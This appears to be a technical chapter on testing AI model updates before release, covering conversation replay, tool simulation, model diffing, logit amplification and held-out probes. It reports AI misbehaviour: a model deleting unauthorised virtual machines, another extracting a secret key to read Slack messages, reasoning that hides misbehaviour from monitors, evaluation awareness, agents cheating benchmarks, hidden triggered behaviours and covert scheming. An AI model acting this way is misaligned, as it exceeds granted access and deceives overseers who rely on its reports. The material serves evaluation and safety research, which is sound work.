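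A team can measure the pipeline's faults before release by replaying the baseline on the baseline's own live conversations. It can't do the same for the candidate, which has no live conversations yet. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.5. Some of the errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance, but several were too large.

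The dates of the sampled conversations also matter, because a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within the life of a single model than it changed between successive models. Some of this variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods but concluded that the latest weeks might have given better forecasts. The variation can also distort comparisons of live rates before and after a release. Giving both models the same prefixes avoids this problem.

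### Simulating tools

Replaying a chat reply usually requires little besides the conversation, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. The files have usually changed since the original conversation, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

Williams and colleagues got around this by having a second language model, GPT-5.4, play the part of the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator writes a plausible result. It has four sources of help:

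- **The original session.** If the candidate makes a call that the old model also made, the simulator can return the same result, including any error message.
- **A copy of the code.** The simulator can run commands on the files as they stood at the time.
- **A database of past tool calls.** It shows what the output of a given tool normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

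To measure realism, the team showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, this judge would choose the simulated ending half the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four sources. A better judge might detect flaws that this one missed. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged later simulations, it chose the simulated ending about 42% of the time. The original session is also less useful when the candidate takes a different route from the old model, which may be when an update has changed something important.

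### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has used replay in system cards since the study. For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, it forecast 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished a task than for GPT-5.5. It found no calculator hacking or new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time and did not correct for testing several misbehaviours, so some of the apparent changes may be false alarms.

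The forecast for coding was less favourable. On replayed tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use inside the company, which is good evidence that the replay's forecast was accurate. In one real case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

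OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports replaying 54,218 Codex tasks through both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A monitor flagged 73 serious actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, a 53% drop. If the models were equally prone to such actions, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

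Part of the fall may be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor relies largely on the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. Astra also showed more signs of suspecting that it was being tested. OpenAI found a similar fall, of about 57%, on tasks where neither model expressed this suspicion, but that comparison doesn't correct for Astra's less revealing reasoning.

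OpenAI also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed the pipeline so much afterwards that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the live rates. A company that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep a working copy of the pipeline that produced them.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats.

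Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. For a given misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts correctly ranked two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They are useful for rough estimates, but a researcher who used them to choose between two models would often choose wrongly.

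Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking on WildChat was also similar to its live rate, so an outsider could have discovered this behaviour from conversations more than a year older than the model.

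Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour common in agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the others. They also give an average error of only 3.6 times for a group of eight misbehaviours that includes all six. They must have calculated the two figures differently, so 37 is best read as a sign of a large gap. The gap is probably due to WildChat containing few agent tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

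Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for those eight misbehaviours from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that it began as a guess.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the ranking from these judgments matched the Petri ranking on 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement is surprising because Petri's scenarios concern serious misconduct, while most WildChat conversations are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether everyday failures are a good guide to serious ones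 or account for much of Petri's overall score.

### How many conversations a replay needs

If a failure occurs at rate $p$, a random sample of $n$ conversations contains at least one case with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

This reaches 95% when $np=\ln 20\approx 3$, so a team needs about $3/p$ conversations.

| Rate of the failure | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of one case | Chance of at least one case in a million |
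|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost 100% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10% |

A single case is rarely enough for an audit to recognise a new pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that theirs would need ten. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A pattern has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times if it is expected to appear 20 times. Twenty cases in 700,000 conversations is a rate of about 0.003%, which is the study's detection threshold. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a pattern with ten cases, and calculator hacking is the only evidence for that so far. If the audit recognised only half of the cases, the team would need twice as many conversations.

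False alarms make rare failures even harder to find. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, it will produce about 700 false alarms in 700,000 replies, and the 20 real cases will be easy to overlook among them. The baseline will also have about 700 false alarms, but if these occur independently, the two totals will typically differ by about 37 through chance, which is more than the number of real cases. OpenAI's graders make such mistakes. It says that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a poor score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

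Measuring a change in how often a model misbehaves takes more data than finding a single case. If a misbehaviour rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 replies and cases occur independently, a team needs nearly 800,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few developers have that many conversations to replay, or the money to have a language model grade them all.

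A team can learn more from the same number of replays by sampling risky conversations more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. If 1% of conversations concern medicines, the team could replay ten times as many of them as a uniform sample would contain and count each failure among them as a tenth of a failure. This makes a dangerous pattern in medical advice much easier to find, but the team has to guess which conversations are risky. For very rare and severe failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests.

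### Later turns, future users and new abilities

A replay normally ends after one reply, so it can miss problems that grow over a conversation. If a candidate is slightly too agreeable, a user may become a little more confident in a bad idea and ask a more leading question, and the next answer may be worse. The prefix also includes the old model's earlier replies, which may steer the candidate toward the old model's tone. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring for the misbehaviours they tracked, but probably less so for harms that build up over weeks, such as emotional dependence.

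A replay can also miss faults in the software around the model. A pipeline that only gives the model a saved conversation would probably not have triggered the Claude Code bug in idle sessions, because the replay has no hour-long pause.

Replayed traffic always comes from the recent past, and what people ask changes. Students write different messages during exams than in the summer, and a news event can change what people ask about overnight. Replaying the latest conversations helps, but they can't include requests that nobody has made yet.

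This limitation is most serious when an update gives a model a new ability. If the old model could only draft emails and the candidate can also send them, no user of the old model will have asked it to send one. However many old conversations the team replays, it won't learn whether the candidate sends emails to the wrong people, so it has to write tests for the new ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across the GPT-5 series don't show that replay would work for such a jump.

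## Finding the differences in paired responses

Replaying 100,000 conversations produces 100,000 pairs of replies, which would take one person about 40 working weeks to read at a minute per pair. A grader can quickly search them for known kinds of misbehaviour, but to find an unknown change, a person or a program has to describe how the replies differ. Language models can do this cheaply, though some of the differences they describe are not real.

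### From response pairs to descriptions

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, compared two models' replies to 1,000 WildChat prompts. For each pair of replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed differences, such as "Model B is more verbose". Software then replaced the models' names with a placeholder and grouped remarks with similar meanings, such as those about length. Gemini summarised each group as a testable statement, such as "provides short and concise answers".

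The software attributed each sentence to the model named in most of the group's remarks. It discarded the group if that model was named in fewer than 65% of them. For example, it would discard a group with 33 remarks that the citation candidate apologised more and 27 that the baseline did.

Pope and colleagues group the prompts by topic before looking for differences. A language model reads 20 pairs of replies on one topic and describes the differences in no more than 100 words. Grouping makes it easier to find a change that is limited to certain topics. Suppose a candidate gives reckless advice in half of its replies about money, and money comes up in 2% of conversations. A random sample of 20 pairs has an 18% chance of including any of this advice, but in a sample of 20 pairs about money, around ten will include it.

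The model writing the descriptions tends to keep finding the most obvious things, so Pope and colleagues tell it from time to time what it has already found and ask for something else. In one comparison, this lowered the number of descriptions that passed the later test from 124 to 117 but made them slightly more varied.

### Testing a description on new pairs

Like Pope and colleagues, Kempf and colleagues test each description on prompts that played no part in writing it, in their case 500 new pairs. A judge model read a description and two replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. It then chose the reply that fitted the description better, or neither. Let $J(h,t_i)$ be 1 if the judge's choice for pair $t_i$ matches description $h$, −1 if it chooses the other model, and 0 if it chooses neither. For $n$ pairs, the frequency and accuracy of the description are

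$$f(h)=\frac{|\{i: J(h,t_i)\neq 0\}|}{n},\qquad \mathrm{acc}(h)=\frac{|\{i: J(h,t_i)=1\}|}{|\{i: J(h,t_i)\neq 0\}|}.$$

Frequency measures how often the stated difference applies, and accuracy measures how often it identifies the right model when it does apply. Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to $f(h)\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h)-1)$, which can rate a rare but clear difference the same as noise. A description that applies to 50 of 500 pairs and is right every time scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to all 500 and is right for 275. The second result may be due to chance, because if a team tested 40 meaningless descriptions that applied to every pair, there would be a better than 40% chance of at least one doing that well.

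Kempf and colleagues tried the method on a small Qwen model that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. Three of the descriptions show how misleading the single score can be:

| What the trained model does | Frequency | Accuracy | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| Makes up or misstates facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

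A team that sorted by the single score would read about the harmful advice last, even though the evidence for it is strong. The judge picked the right model in all 17 pairs where it applied, which a judge that was guessing would do only once in about 131,000 attempts.

Pope and colleagues use a grader that scores one reply at a time, from 0 to 100, on how well it fits the description of one model rather than the other. They summarise the scores as an AUC, the chance that a random reply from that model scores higher than a random reply from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

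This test is less sensitive to rare differences. If the Qwen model gives harmful advice in 3.4% of replies and its other replies are indistinguishable from the original model's, the AUC is about 0.52. Pope and colleagues calculate that a description may need an AUC of about 0.60 to pass, even with 400 replies. Grouping prompts by topic helps too, because a fault that appears in half of the replies about investments would give an AUC of about 0.75 on those prompts.

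Testing many descriptions at once causes false alarms, as testing many categories in a regression suite does. A Bonferroni correction would prevent most of them, but it would also reject many real differences. Pope and colleagues use the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\leq \frac{i}{M}\,q,$$

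then accept that description and every one with a smaller p-value. They set $q$ to 0.05, which keeps the average share of false descriptions among the accepted ones to about 5%. If 41 of 135 descriptions pass, the weakest of them needed a p-value of about 0.015 or less, and roughly two of the 41 may be false.

A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but some of its details may still be wrong. Many descriptions combine several differences in tone, content and format, and the grader may be relying on only one of them. Before acting on a serious claim, a person should read some of the replies behind it.

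### Recovering planted personas

Pope and colleagues checked that the method finds known changes by telling a small Gemini model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, a supporter of gun rights or someone interested in art. They compared its replies with the same model's replies without the instruction. They repeated this comparison four times for each of 36 personas, and looked for the persona in replies to prompts about the other 35 traits.

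In every run, at least one description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the groups of prompts led to such a description. For example, when the altered model was told to answer as a Hindu, it replied to a prompt about same-sex attraction by discussing the Vedas and dharma, and the resulting description mentioned a Hindu point of view.

Some personas were much harder to find than others. A desire to influence the world was revealed by 88% of the prompt groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights by only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to express it. Prompts about wanting a large following exposed 95% of the personas, while those about political conservatism exposed 41%.

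The 65% is approximate, because another model decided whether each description matched the persona. Two of the researchers checked 60 of these decisions and agreed with each other only 77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the model. The task was also easier than most real cases, since an instruction to adopt a persona affects a large share of replies, while a side effect of training may be much subtler.

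### Three real modifications

Pope and colleagues then compared three modified models with their originals, using three sets of prompts. The first set contained questions about whether the model would say various statements about values and personality. The second contained sentences from Wikipedia about people, professions and beliefs for the model to finish. The third, TruthfulQA, contained questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed.

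| Modification | Persona statements (of 135) | Wikipedia sentences (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

The first modified model was Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. As expected, it worked through questions step by step. It also rejected harm more consistently, was more likely to describe itself as an AI without personal goals, and occasionally used Chinese political rhetoric. Some of these side effects were improvements, which Pope and colleagues suggest may have come from DeepSeek's own training.

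On a conventional yes-or-no persona test, the new Llama model's probability of agreeing with statements about narcissism rose by only 0.04. But its written answers differed enough from the original's for the grader to tell the models apart with an AUC of 0.90. The original's answers bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements, often with anecdotes and flattery, while the new model's answers analysed what the statements meant.

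The second modification changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B using ROME, the editing method that had made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36% to 98%, and the yes-or-no persona scores changed by only 0.015 on average. But in its free-form answers, the edited model often drifted into politics and human rights in Albania, Belarus and the USSR, regardless of the prompt. It described film actors as exiles, political prisoners and assassination victims.

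One edit had made the model say that the theatre director Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. Another had placed a different man in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. These edits probably caused the drift, though Pope and colleagues did not test that by leaving them out. The model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires, perhaps because the edits used a question format.

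More worryingly, the edited model was more willing to justify harm and deception, though the evidence for this is weaker. A description of its attitude to deception had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.88 for the one about actors becoming political figures. The number of descriptions that passed also depended on the grader. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, 29 passed with the main grader, but only 14 and 17 with two others. With all three graders, the results showed that editing had changed the model less than the reasoning training and more than the unlearning. Still, a team should be cautious about a difference that only one grader can detect.

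The third modification was a version of Llama 2 7B that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. No description passed on the persona prompts. But when the model finished sentences about real people and religions, it more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. Pope and colleagues might have missed these side effects if they had used only the persona prompts. The effect was mild, with no AUC above 0.644. None of the ten or so descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the unlearning had affected subjects well beyond the one the researchers wanted to remove.

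The prompts therefore limit what this method can find, just as they limit an ordinary test suite. Unlike a test suite, though, the method doesn't require anyone to predict the form of the change. Someone writing tests for the edited model might have thought to check its knowledge of theatre directors, but probably not whether it called actors political prisoners. Each description cost about nine cents to write and test, excluding the cost of generating the replies, so a team can afford to try many kinds of prompt.

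### Two Gemini versions and a hidden assumption

Kempf and colleagues applied their method to a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a later preview. They found that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. Using a simple text search, they then found that the share of replies containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The method's description of the change in tables applied to 11.4% of the new pairs, close to the 13.2-point increase measured by the search.

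The text search is a good check because it doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. It is easy to do for tables but hard for most changes in tone or judgement. Across all the descriptions of the Gemini versions, accuracy averaged 63%, compared with more than 87% for the specially trained models in the same study. The differences between successive versions of a real product may be subtler than the odd behaviours that researchers train into models.

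Researchers trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman, and the method did not detect this assumption. It did find that the trained model gave shorter answers, repeated itself and made more factual mistakes, which were all side effects of the training. A second method, which compared features that another network identified in the text, also missed the assumption.

The trained model did assume the user was female when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to elicit that assumption. Kempf and colleagues generated 200 more replies to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the replies assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

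The judge was also unreliable. It sometimes classed advice containing "especially for women" as assuming a female user, and sometimes treated nearly identical advice as neutral. But a perfect judge would not have helped much, because the replies were almost the same. To reveal a difference, a team would have needed prompts like the one about the wedding, and it would have had no particular reason to write them.

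### Agents that write their own prompts

An agent can look for differences beyond a fixed set of prompts by writing its own and following up on anything odd in the responses. Google DeepMind's "diffing agent" has up to ten rounds to send messages to two models, and can get up to five replies per prompt from each. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report no difference if its ideas don't hold up. Google DeepMind ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

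When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. This matters because an agent that can keep trying new prompts will eventually see two replies that differ by chance. Google DeepMind expects giving the final check to a separate agent would reduce these false alarms further.

To test whether the agents could find real differences, the researchers gave one model a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition. One such instruction was to answer in French whenever a prompt had fewer than 30 words. An agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is nearly right. The agents were generally better at identifying the changed behaviour than the condition that triggered it. If none of the starting prompts met the condition, an agent had to discover it on its own. In one such case, the model was told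 to use British spelling whenever the prompt contained a spelling mistake, and the agent missed both the behaviour and its trigger.

The researchers also tried subtler changes, such as making replies 10% longer or changing the indentation of the model's Python code. Agents that could compare two models nearly always did better than agents that saw only the changed one. In one test, the model changed its indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The comparing agent noticed that one model used four spaces and the other two, but missed the connection with animals. The agent that saw only the changed model reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats "Barnaby", which may well have been true but was unrelated to the change. Comparing the models filters out such quirks because both models have them.

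Google DeepMind's agents also missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender, even though they could have asked it about wedding clothes. The researchers attribute this to the trained model, whose other differences from the original were more noticeable. That is a reasonable defence of the agents, which did report real differences, but a developer whose update had accidentally introduced the assumption would still not have known about it.

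### Tests that report only that something changed

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a behaviour has changed, and can investigate later. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe a test for this that works like a series of bets. Both models answer the same prompts, and a grader scores each reply for something like toxicity. A small neural network looks at the earlier scores and bets on how the next ones will differ. Its wealth starts at $W_0=1$ and changes after each batch:

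$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times S_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the return on the latest bet. If the two models' scores follow the same pattern, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test raises an alarm when it does. A team can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary 5% significance test, checking again and again would push the rate of false alarms above 5%.

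Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B and saved ten versions that had changed by different amounts. For the versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. When both sets of replies came from the same model, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. A team can set a tolerance so that the test ignores changes no larger than those caused by, for example, a different sampling setting.

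An update can change behaviours it was not meant to affect, so these can be worth testing too. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on several collections of ordinary tasks. The version trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became more toxic than another Llama model deliberately trained to refuse less.

The test needs a score, so someone must first decide what to measure, such as toxicity. Richter and colleagues also say they did not design it for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

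### Amplifying a rare difference

A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a raw score, called a logit, before choosing one. A developer who can see both models' logits can find changes that rarely appear in the text.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way of exaggerating what an update did:

$$\text{amplified}=\text{after}+\alpha\,(\text{after}-\text{before}),$$

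where "before" and "after" are the two models' logits and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose an update raises the odds of one word over another from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 250. With $\alpha=1$, amplification multiplies the odds by four again, to about 1 to 62. The software does this for each fragment of the reply, so the effect can build up.

Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, about one reply in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at $\alpha=0.3$, one in 30 was. A team that sampled only 1,000 replies would probably have missed the problem without amplification, but would have seen dozens of harmful replies with it.

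The numbers depend on a model's judgement of what counts as harmful, which looks too strict in places. One sample reply it labelled harmful suggests that the woman get a gun, but another suggests building a friendship with her husband first. Amplification also exaggerates how common a behaviour is, so anyone who finds a worrying reply has to measure the real rate on the ordinary candidate. The amplification strength, $\alpha$, needs adjusting for each update, too. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the same $\alpha$ produces a different shift in logits for each one, so a team can't compare two updates just by using the same setting.

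A related method, adversarial decoding, also magnifies the differences in logits between a trained model and a reference model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested it on AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, and reported that it performed as well as a method that analyses the change in the weights. The weight-based method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those that had learned it from example conversations. Adversarial decoding can also work without the original model, by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

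*Diff Mining* (2026) suggests that logits may reveal a change even on text unrelated to it, which could help with finding assumptions that a model rarely states. But large differences in logits are often trivial. Kempf and colleagues looked for where the two Gemini versions differed most, and mainly found changes in formatting, such as whether an equation had one dollar sign or two around it. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to words in a large body of text, and also found very fine distinctions, including how well each model predicted "were" in "if you were".

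### Comparing the models' internals

A crosscoder is a separate network that compares two models' internal activity. It learns a dictionary for both models that breaks this activity down into features, patterns that ideally each correspond to one recognisable idea. The standard design tends to treat features as shared even when only one model has them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model.

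Researchers compared the Chinese model Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is good evidence that the feature controls the behaviour. Anthropic reports that the method found this feature in all five attempts.

One comparison can produce thousands of features that seem to belong to only one model, and Anthropic expects few of them to matter for safety. In tests on artificial data, Jiralerspong and Bricken's design found more of the true differences than the standard design, but it usually also reported more false ones. Training can also change how a model represents an idea without adding a new one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that these methods can't yet distinguish a new idea from a changed representation of an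 old one, so a feature that seems new needs further testing.

A tool that searches for new features may miss an update that only makes a model use an existing feature more often. Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but the earlier version of GPT-4o was sycophantic too. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared part of their dictionary to transfer a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, which suggests that both models already had some representation of it. Comparing the replies would probably detect extra flattery more directly.

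### Deciding which differences matter

Most of the differences these methods find are harmless. For example, Google DeepMind's agents found two differences between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro that aren't good reasons to stop a release: the models preferred different algorithms for calculating Fibonacci numbers, and the newer model added emojis to scripts meant to be read aloud.

Ranking the findings automatically helps only a little. Google DeepMind asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair of models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite, it chose an extra line break at the end of every reply, a stock heading after code, and the newer model's greater willingness to answer potentially unsafe requests. Most developers would want to investigate the unsafe requests first, but the line break could also matter to a customer whose software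 requires an exact output.

Kempf and colleagues had three models rate each description from 1 to 5 for how interesting it was. The simple statement that the Qwen model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice scored 2.67, while a longer description of much the same behaviour, which mentioned overconfident and counter-intuitive solutions, scored 4.33. A team that read only the descriptions scoring above 4 would have missed the simple statement.

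For the citation update, suppose a comparison finds that the candidate:

- says more often that it can't find a source;
- uses tables in 10% more of its replies;
- leaves out a warning about drug interactions in 1 of every 2,000 replies.

The first change is probably what the team wanted, though it should check that the candidate still gives a source when a good one exists. The tables may be welcome on a website but a nuisance in an app that reads replies aloud. The missing warning is by far the rarest change, but it could put someone in hospital. The team can't rank these changes properly by frequency or accuracy, because neither measures how they affect users. Someone who knows the product has to decide, and should probably ask a pharmacist about the drug warning.

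If the team decides the missing warning is a defect, it can add the conversations that revealed the defect to its regression suite and retrain the candidate. Rerunning those conversations will show whether the candidate now gives the warning in those cases. To find out whether it gives the warning more generally, the team needs new scenarios that had no influence on the repair.

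## Held-out behavioural probes: testing whether a change generalises

Suppose the team retrains the citation candidate on 40 conversations about medicines, and the new version gives the right warning in all 40. It may have learned to warn people about dangerous combinations of drugs, or only to add a warning to conversations that look like those 40. Two new scenarios could help the team find out which. In one, a traveller lists the tablets she takes and asks which to pack in her hand luggage. In the other, a carer asks for help tidying a medication timetable. The list and the timetable each include a dangerous combination, and neither person asks about it.

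A model that gives the warning in such cases has probably acquired a general tendency to give it, while one that gives it only in familiar conversations has only learned to pass the test.

### What a probe can be held out from

At a minimum, the team keeps the probe's scenarios out of the training data, so the model can't pass by memorising them. It could still pass by learning from near-copies. For example, if the training data includes someone with a headache asking about taking aspirin with warfarin, a probe about taking ibuprofen with warfarin for back pain changes only the painkiller and the ailment.

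The team also has to avoid choosing versions by their probe scores, because the score of a version chosen that way partly reflects luck.

Under the strictest separation, the developers themselves never see the probe. Developers who have read the probe about the carer's timetable will tend to write training examples about timetables, perhaps without noticing. If they have never seen it, a good result is much stronger evidence that the repair generalises.

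*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applies all of these separations to AI agents doing a developer's job. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents invented training methods to fix one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, in small open models. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test items. They never saw the name or contents of a further benchmark, whose data was stored under a user account they couldn't read.

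These precautions were sensible, since a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In ten of those, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get the data past the reviewer.

Chen and colleagues required the held-out benchmark to test the same fault in a different setting. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different faults, so a good repair for one can leave the other in place. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the held-out setting was an agent that uses tools.

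### Withholding whole kinds of behaviour

Experiments on much smaller models showed how different the setting has to be. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) introduced BELUGA, a method for measuring what a model learns from training on behavioural tests. They used BERT models for three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, spotting duplicate questions, and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

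Each task had a suite of tests for specific behaviours, such as treating "not good" as negative. Related behaviours formed a class, such as negation or fairness. The tests also came in three types. Some had one right answer, some checked that a small edit, such as changing a name, left the answer unchanged, and some checked that an edit moved the answer in a known direction.

Luz de Araujo and Roth trained models on part of a suite and tested them on the rest, withholding more each time. Their published scores combine the pass rate on the tests with accuracy on ordinary data. Separating the two gives these average pass rates for a sentiment model that trained on reviews and then only on tests:

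| What the training left out | Withheld tests passed |
|---|---|
| The whole suite | 61% |
| Some examples of every behaviour | 100% |
| One behaviour at a time | 91% |
| One class of behaviour at a time | 80% |
| One type of test at a time | 55% |

A team that withheld only individual examples would have reported a perfect score. With a whole type of test withheld, the model did worse on that type than if it had never trained on the suite. Its accuracy on ordinary film reviews also fell from 92% to 82%.

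The reading model did even worse. After the same kind of training, it scored nearly perfectly on the tests with one right answer, but the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 85% to 4%. Some of these models answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage or a full stop. A model that does this passes a test that checks only whether an edit changes the answer, because its useless answer stays the same.

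Mixing ordinary examples into the training largely prevented this collapse, but it didn't make what the model learned generalise reliably. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 24 combinations of training schedule and method. On unseen classes of behaviour, 20 of the 24 improved the combined score for sentiment, seven improved it for duplicate questions and none improved it for reading.

Withholding a single behaviour can also give a misleading result, because the model may learn a rule from similar behaviours that doesn't apply to the withheld one. For example, swapping the names in "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" leaves the meaning unchanged, but swapping them in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes it. A model trained only on the dating questions may learn that the order of names never matters, and then fail every held-out question about lying.

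BERT is an old model, but Chen and colleagues found much the same problem in newer ones. When their agents could see only one benchmark for prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. It closed 2.0% of the gap on one benchmark the agents had never seen and widened the gap by 11.9% on another.

They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark. All three improved results on their own benchmark, two of them by a lot, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

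Using several benchmarks at once gave much better results. The top method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Training on tests can therefore teach a model something general if the tests are varied enough, but a team needs a held-out probe to know whether this has happened.

### Training against scheming

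A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developer doesn't share. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. The rate of covert actions across a varied set of test scenarios fell from 13% to 0.4%.

We would hope to see this result if training had changed the model's disposition. But o3 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that, in Schoen's experiments, such reasoning reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising tests more often.

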